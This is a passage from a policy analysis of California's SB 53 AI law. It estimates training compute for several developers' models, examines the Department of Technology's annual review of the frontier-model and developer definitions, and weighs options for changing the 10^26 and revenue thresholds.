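The lower tier may therefore be empty, or it may include companies that outsiders can't identify, because the main public sign of membership is a transparency report for a released model. The report doesn't have to include the developer's compute or revenue, so a reader might not be able to tell whether the company was required to publish it or did so voluntarily.

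### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi

Chinese developers of open-weight models are easier to place, because many of them publish both numbers that the usual formula needs. These estimates cover the original training run only. V4 Pro is from 2026 and the other three are from 2025:

| Developer and model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
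| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 9% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2% |

Later training would not close gaps of this size. To reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have had to use more than 30 times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for Kimi K2's original training run. Newer models may well be larger, but a successor to Kimi K2 with three times the active parameters and three times the training tokens would still reach only 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

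Alibaba's position is the least certain of the four because it also makes closed models. It has described one of these, Qwen3-Max, as having more than 1 trillion parameters and training on 36 trillion tokens, without saying how many parameters are active for each token. To reach the threshold, the model would need about 463 billion active parameters, or 46 per cent of 1 trillion. Kimi K2 uses about 3 per cent of its parameters for each token and Qwen3-235B-A22B about 9 per cent. If Qwen3-Max uses a similar share, it is well below the threshold.

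Fine-tuning Qwen is unlikely to make Airbnb a frontier developer. Even if a court adopted the broadest reading of the act and counted all of Alibaba's compute toward Airbnb's total, Airbnb would still have to add about 9.5 × 10^25 operations to Qwen3-235B-A22B, far more than training a customer-service assistant requires. The dispute over fine-tuning will matter more once open-weight models approach 10^26 operations.

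If one of the four Chinese companies crosses the compute threshold, its tier will depend on who owns it. Alibaba has revenue of more than $100 billion a year, mostly from online shopping, and Xiaomi has tens of billions, mostly from phones, appliances and cars, so both would be in the upper tier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed DeepSeek. If he controls both, the fund's revenue would count towards DeepSeek's total. Moonshot is a startup with no such parent, so it is the most likely of the four to fall in the lower tier.

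### Mistral

Mistral, a French company, is in a similar position. Its Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, and the usual formula gives the number of training tokens it would need to reach the threshold:

```
10^26 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 tokens
```

Mistral Large 4 is almost certainly not a frontier model under SB 53. Its original training run would have needed about 340 trillion tokens to cross the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. V4 Pro, which has the same number of active parameters, trained on about a tenth as many. Meta used about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, which was unusually high among models with published figures. If Mistral had used 40 trillion, the original run would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and later training would have had to use more than seven times that amount to cross the threshold. With a token count near 40 trillion, the model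 would probably still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The calculation applies to only one model, so Mistral could still be a frontier developer if it had trained a private teacher model using more than 10^26 operations. Mistral Large 4's parameter count neither suggests nor rules out such a teacher. Mistral's 2025 revenue was probably below $500 million, so a training run of that size in 2026 would have put it in the lower tier.

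## The Department of Technology's annual review of the definitions

Only the Legislature can change SB 53's thresholds, but section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code requires the California Department of Technology to review them every year. The first review is due by 1 January 2027 and ends in a report to the Legislature.

The Department is a slightly surprising choice because it receives little of the information that SB 53 generates. It usually approves and oversees the state's own technology projects, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to Cal OES, while covered employees can report concerns to the Attorney General. Both offices must produce anonymised annual summaries, but only from 1 January 2027, the day the Department's own report is due. The act gives the Department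 no power to demand training records, so its first review must rely largely on public evidence and what developers volunteer.

### Three definitions and their aims

The Department first assesses recent evidence and developments relevant to the act's purposes. It then recommends whether and how to update three definitions, so that they reflect current technology, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards. AGORA's copy of the act sets an aim for each one:

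| Definition | Current test | What the updated definition should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Foundation models at the frontier of AI development |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue, with affiliates | Well-resourced frontier developers |

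None of these aims mentions danger. Suppose a model trained in 2026 with 2 × 10^26 operations can help someone make a pathogen. By 2029 it may be far behind the best models, but it will be just as able to help. Read literally, the first aim favours a threshold that drops this model. The act's findings support that reading, because they concentrate on "the very most advanced" systems and leave models behind the frontier to possible later legislation. The Department could answer that the review must also serve the act's purposes, which include warning the public about catastrophic risks, but this argument has less support.

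The review can address most of the open questions about coverage. The rule for counting compute is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the Department could recommend how to count the compute used to generate synthetic data or reinforcement learning attempts. It could also recommend how to treat companies that fine-tune someone else's model. The review does not cover the definition of "affiliate", but a new definition of a large frontier developer could explain what control means. The review also does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, although that definition determines which accidents are reported to the state.

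### The recommendations bind nobody

If the Department recommends a threshold of 10^27 operations, a developer whose largest model took 2 × 10^26 keeps all its duties until the Legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. The Legislature does not have to vote on the recommendation or give a reason for ignoring it. Orrick expects the thresholds to change so that the law covers only the most advanced models, but warns that this is not guaranteed.

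Adopting the Department's recommendations would take time even if the Legislature supported them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, though an urgency bill passed by a two-thirds vote could take effect immediately. Compute for the biggest models is growing about fivefold a year, so a threshold equal to a fifth of the largest training run when the Department recommends it would equal about a twenty-fifth a year later.

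A recommendation could still matter in court. For example, the Department might propose stating that a company is not a frontier developer if it only fine-tunes another company's model. A startup facing a retaliation claim could cite the proposal as an official view of what the act already means. The employee suing it could reply that the Department wouldn't propose an exemption that already existed. Neither argument would bind the judge, so a developer couldn't rely on the report for legal protection.

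### The power that legislators removed

When the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed SB 53 in July 2025, the bill let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. SB 1047 would have given the Government Operations Agency a similar power over covered models, but a new board would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect, according to the bill's digest on the legislative database LegiPlex. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 replaced the Attorney General's power with the Department's annual report.

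This change also narrowed the bill to meet opposition, and there is a reasonable argument for it. The Attorney General enforces the act, so under the earlier version the same official would have decided which companies he could sue. A company planning a training run a year ahead would have had to guess how he might change the definition. An Attorney General friendlier to the industry might also have used the same power to narrow the definition and exempt developers that the Legislature meant to cover.

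California lost a faster way to change the definitions. A regulation needs public notice and comment, but not a majority in both houses or a place in the legislative calendar. The Future of Privacy Forum credits the final version with some "definitional adaptability", which seems generous, since the Legislature could always amend its own statute and ask an agency for advice. The review adds a deadline and a public reason to reconsider the definitions.

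### What the Department has done so far

The California Department of Technology does not appear to have published a draft, consultation paper or report. In May 2026 its web page on the act repeated section 22757.14 and the current definitions. In the state's register of mandated reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed due dates of 1 January each year from 2027 to 2030 and no end date for the duty. It showed no filed report as of early August 2026.

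The Department may still be working on the review and on schedule. It has until 1 January, and the act does not require it to publish a draft, hold a hearing or invite public comments. It must take account of stakeholders' views, but it could do that in private meetings. The state's usual procedure for public comment on new rules does not apply, because the result is a recommendation and not a regulation.

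### Five factors, sometimes in conflict

Subdivision (b) tells the Department what to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards, or in federal law, guidance or regulations for managing catastrophic risk;
- input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how far a person can tell, before starting to train or deploy a model, that the act will apply;
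- how complex it is to determine coverage, with a preference for simpler tests;
- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

The act does not rank the factors, and improving a definition on one can make it worse on another. Under the current definition, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. This settles the company's status early but requires evidence of its intention. If the Legislature deleted "intends to use" so that the definition applied only once the total passed 10^26, the test would be simpler and easier to check against the records, but safety staff would lack the act's whistleblower protection for much of the run.

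Choosing between compute and capability involves a similar tradeoff. A developer can plan its compute before training but can't know a model's capabilities for certain until later. Outsiders can test those capabilities once the model is released, whereas they can rarely check the compute total for a closed model. The third factor still leaves some room for capability tests, because it refers to knowing before training "or" deployment. Testing the finished model would give the developer an answer before release, but too late for rules meant to apply during training or while the company's own staff use the model.

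The most direct way to improve verification would be to require developers to publish their training compute. This would be a new disclosure duty rather than a new definition, so it falls outside the three topics on which the Department must advise. The section does not prevent the Department from suggesting it.

Subdivision (b) lists international and federal rules but not other states' laws, even though New York and Illinois have copied both of California's thresholds and companies have an interest in keeping the three states aligned. The Department can consider the other states' laws through stakeholder input or as part of the general evidence, but it has no instruction to match them.

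### Whether a secret federal designation counts

Under the first factor, the Department "shall align with a definition adopted in a federal law or regulation", rather than only consider it, to the extent that the definition is consistent with the act's purposes. The Department could therefore have to recommend a federal definition even if it would prefer a different one.

In Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The order appears to let the NSA and its director decide which models qualify as frontier models, instead of using a published number. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. She says the process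 has no published criteria or legal basis and relies on government pressure and the companies' reluctance to resist it.

The best argument that California must align is that an executive order can have the force of law when it rests on a power granted by Congress or the Constitution. If "federal law" includes such an order, and the order defines frontier models as those the NSA's director designates, that might be the "definition".

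This argument is weak. Under the act, the Department must consider federal "law, guidance, or regulations", but its duty to align covers only a law or regulation. The legislature evidently meant some federal documents to inform the Department without binding it, and a framework that asks for developers' cooperation looks more like guidance. A designation also names particular models rather than defining a class, so the Department could not use a list of models from 2026 to decide whether the act should apply to one trained in 2028.

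Even if the order counts as federal law, secrecy is another problem. SB 53 is meant to increase transparency, and subdivision (b) favors definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. A company can't apply classified criteria to a model it hasn't yet trained, and the Department couldn't publish them in its report. The duty to align therefore probably doesn't apply, and there may not even be a "similar threshold" for the Department to consider.

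De Mooy's own proposal would be more useful to California. She accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable. She would let the government keep its detailed tests classified but have it publish the compute or capability threshold that triggers a review, which would change over time. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on the strength of encryption and the performance of computers. If a federal regulation contained such a threshold, the Department would have to take seriously its duty to align its definitions with federal ones.

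A statute from Congress would raise the same issue more sharply. Tam, in *United States*, a November 2026 summary for the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and notes that the bills in Congress have not yet become law. If the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act passed with its revenue condition for every frontier developer, aligning with it would mean recommending the end of California's lower tier. The Department could refuse, arguing that this would defeat SB 53's purposes, since a well-funded laboratory without sales would no longer have to publish a transparency report. The federal statute might also override the state law directly.

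### Keeping, raising or lowering 10^26

The choice of number depends on which of two things California wants the threshold to track. It can follow the largest training runs, or it can hold capability constant, which means lowering the number as algorithms improve. With fivefold growth in the largest runs and a threefold efficiency gain each year, starting from 10^26 in 2026, the two aims give:

```
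                            2026           2027           2028
follow the largest runs     1.0 × 10^26    5.0 × 10^26    2.5 × 10^27
hold capability constant    1.0 × 10^26    3.3 × 10^25    1.1 × 10^25
```

By 2028 the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 225. Both growth rates are uncertain, but no plausible correction to them would make the thresholds match. Keeping the current threshold satisfies neither aim, but it is a compromise between them.

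There are some practical reasons to keep the threshold at 10^26. Reason Foundation considers the current thresholds clear and narrow for now, though it thinks the definition of a frontier model could be better. Companies have already planned around the number, and it matches New York's and Illinois's. Keeping it seems the easiest recommendation to defend in the first report, because the act will have been in force for only a year and the state will not yet have published its incident summaries.

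Raising the threshold best fits the act's stated aims and Orrick's expectation that only the most advanced models will stay in scope. If the Legislature raised it to 10^27 operations, a company whose models all fell between the old and new thresholds would stop being a frontier developer when the amendment took effect. The act would no longer require it to report incidents, even for models that people were still using. The Legislature could avoid this by applying the higher threshold only to models trained after a set date, but that would make the rule more complicated.

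The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk class, when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also put a smaller model in this class on grounds such as wide reach, which the Act presumes when the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Unlike California's Department of Technology, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure. It does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

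"International standard" usually refers to documents from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, not to an EU statute. The Department can treat the statute as evidence but has no duty to align with it. Adopting the EU's number would also not reproduce the EU's test, because the European Commission has its own rules on what to count and when to make exceptions.

Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would settle several doubtful cases at once. "Frontier developer" includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so old models would count:

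| Model or company | Estimate | Effect of a 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta becomes a large frontier developer beyond reasonable doubt |
| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Nvidia does too |
| Microsoft's MAI-1-preview | Reaches 10^25 in about 20 days on 15,000 H100s | Microsoft very probably does |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 1.2 × 10^25 if trained on 40 trillion tokens | Mistral probably becomes a frontier developer |
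| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.4 × 10^24 for the original run | Later training of about 6 per cent would be enough |

These companies would need time to prepare, because without a transition period the large ones would need a published framework on the day the amendment took effect. The rule would also cover much smaller organisations. At the falling prices used earlier, 10^25 operations would cost about $4 million in 2026, which some universities and young startups could afford. These organisations would have only the lighter duties, but a threshold that low would be hard to reconcile with the findings about sparing smaller companies.

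Support for lowering the compute threshold is mostly indirect. Applying Heim and Koessler's tenfold safety margin would lower it to 10^25. Singer and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), presented the annual report as the law's response to the possibility that efficient training would produce riskier models below 10^26. That possibility supports revisiting the definition and lowering the threshold, but it supports testing capability directly just as well.

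The Department could recommend a different compute threshold for each tier. It could set 10^25 operations for the basic transparency report and incident reporting, and add a higher compute condition for large frontier developers. The lower threshold would be meant to cover dangerous models, and the higher one the leading companies. This would be harder to explain than the current test, but it would avoid a compromise between the two aims.

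### Testing capability or counting research spending

The California Report is the main support for looking beyond compute. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* describes it as favouring several factors together. The trade groups that wanted the law to focus on model risk should also prefer capability tests in principle, though they might object to whichever test the state picked.

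On CAISI's cybersecurity tasks, for example, a threshold of 50 per cent would cover GPT-5.5 and exclude V4 Pro. But allowing V4 Pro more attempts at each task might take it over 50 per cent without any further training. The definition would have to specify the number of attempts, the software tools available and the version of the test, and someone would have to update all three. Publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, but keeping them secret would prevent developers from checking whether they were covered.

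Capability tests therefore work better as a supplement to the compute threshold than as a replacement for it. A definition could cover any model above 10^26 operations and any smaller model that reached a set score. It would then include efficient but dangerous models, and most developers could still tell early from their compute whether they were covered. But small companies would have to test their models to find out whether they had duties, so some of the cost would fall on companies the legislature wanted to spare.

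Counting research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, would affect which tier a developer falls into more than which models are covered. It fits the Department's instruction to cover "well-resourced" developers better than revenue does, because a laboratory with plenty of money but no sales would enter the upper tier.

The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) describes a related proposal, a California ballot initiative that would create an independent state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined partly by substantial AI research and development in California. This location requirement would give the state a firmer claim to jurisdiction than it has under SB 53. But it would exclude foreign developers whose only tie to California is offering their models there, and it would give companies a reason to move their researchers out of state.

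### Covering only the leading developers

Curl's "middle path" in Lawfare would limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This fits the second aim closely, because it excludes a company that customises a frontier model without being at the frontier itself. However, "substantial" is vague. Airbnb would be easy to exclude, but it's less clear whether the definition would cover a bank with 400 AI engineers, or a company like Cursor that further trains open-weight models as part of its main product.

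A relative threshold would be more precise. The law could cover developers whose largest training run used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run in the world. This threshold would adjust automatically, but developers would need their rivals' confidential compute figures to apply it. One company's huge training run could also suddenly exempt another company from the law.

An official list would let companies and the public know which developers the act covers. But a state agency would need enough information to compile the list, and the current act doesn't let the Department demand any. The Legislature would also have to decide whether a company could challenge its inclusion.

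Scored against four of the factors, the options look like this. (Stakeholder input is left out because it is not a property of a definition.)

| Option | Match with other rules | Known before training? | Simple? | Verifiable by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^26 | New York and Illinois | Usually | Fairly | Rarely for closed models |
| Raise to 10^27 | Neither of those states nor the EU | Usually | Fairly, but older models need a rule | Rarely for closed models |
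| Lower to 10^25 | EU number, but not its counting rules | Usually | Fairly | Better for large companies, which would be far above it |
| Add capability tests | Partly the EU | No, but possible before release | No | Yes, with access to the model and test |
| Count research spending | No exact match | Usually, if based on the previous year | Needs accounting rules | Partly for listed companies |
| Publish a list of leading developers | No exact match | Yes, for those already on it | Yes for companies, no for the state | The list, yes; the reasons, perhaps not |

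No option is best on every factor. The compute options are best for determining coverage early, which matters most for a law that applies during training. They are weaker on verification, but requiring developers to disclose their compute could narrow that gap more easily than replacing the threshold.

### The November 2026 reports

The main proposals in two reports published in November concern matters other than the definitions. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, came out on 10 November. It treats coverage as an early choice for California, but under SB 53 the state agencies can only interpret the definitions and advise. The study's summary recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that serious incidents are reported to the government, and prepare for AI that automates its own research. The summary does not recommend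 a new compute or revenue threshold.

The governor's panel had different instructions. In September Newsom had asked the Government Operations Agency, which contains the Department of Technology, and Cal OES for recommendations by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) lists the subjects as outside evaluators, independent verification of safety frameworks, a shutdown mechanism and wider incident reporting. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework, so a rule requiring independent verification of the frameworks that state law demands would automatically cover only developers that meet the present test.

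The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November are less clear about scope. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", along with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Taken literally, this would cover a five-person company making an app that identifies birds. CalMatters, in a story that the Long Beach Post republished, describes one of the main proposals more narrowly, as requiring "developers of large AI systems" to show that they could shut down their models in an emergency. It also reports that the panel looked only at catastrophic risk, so the panel probably did not mean to include such a small company. Neither account mentions a change to the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds.

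A bill based on the panel's work would still need definitions, and SB 53's are the obvious ones to reuse. Their faults would then matter more. A company just above 10^26 operations now has to publish some basic information and report serious incidents. If the same threshold triggered independent testing and a state power to order a shutdown, being at 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.01 × 10^26 would be worth a great deal of money to a company, and developers would have far more reason to dispute how to count operations.

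Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December and can introduce bills before the Department's report is due. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. But Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and will not be in the state Senate to sponsor an amendment.
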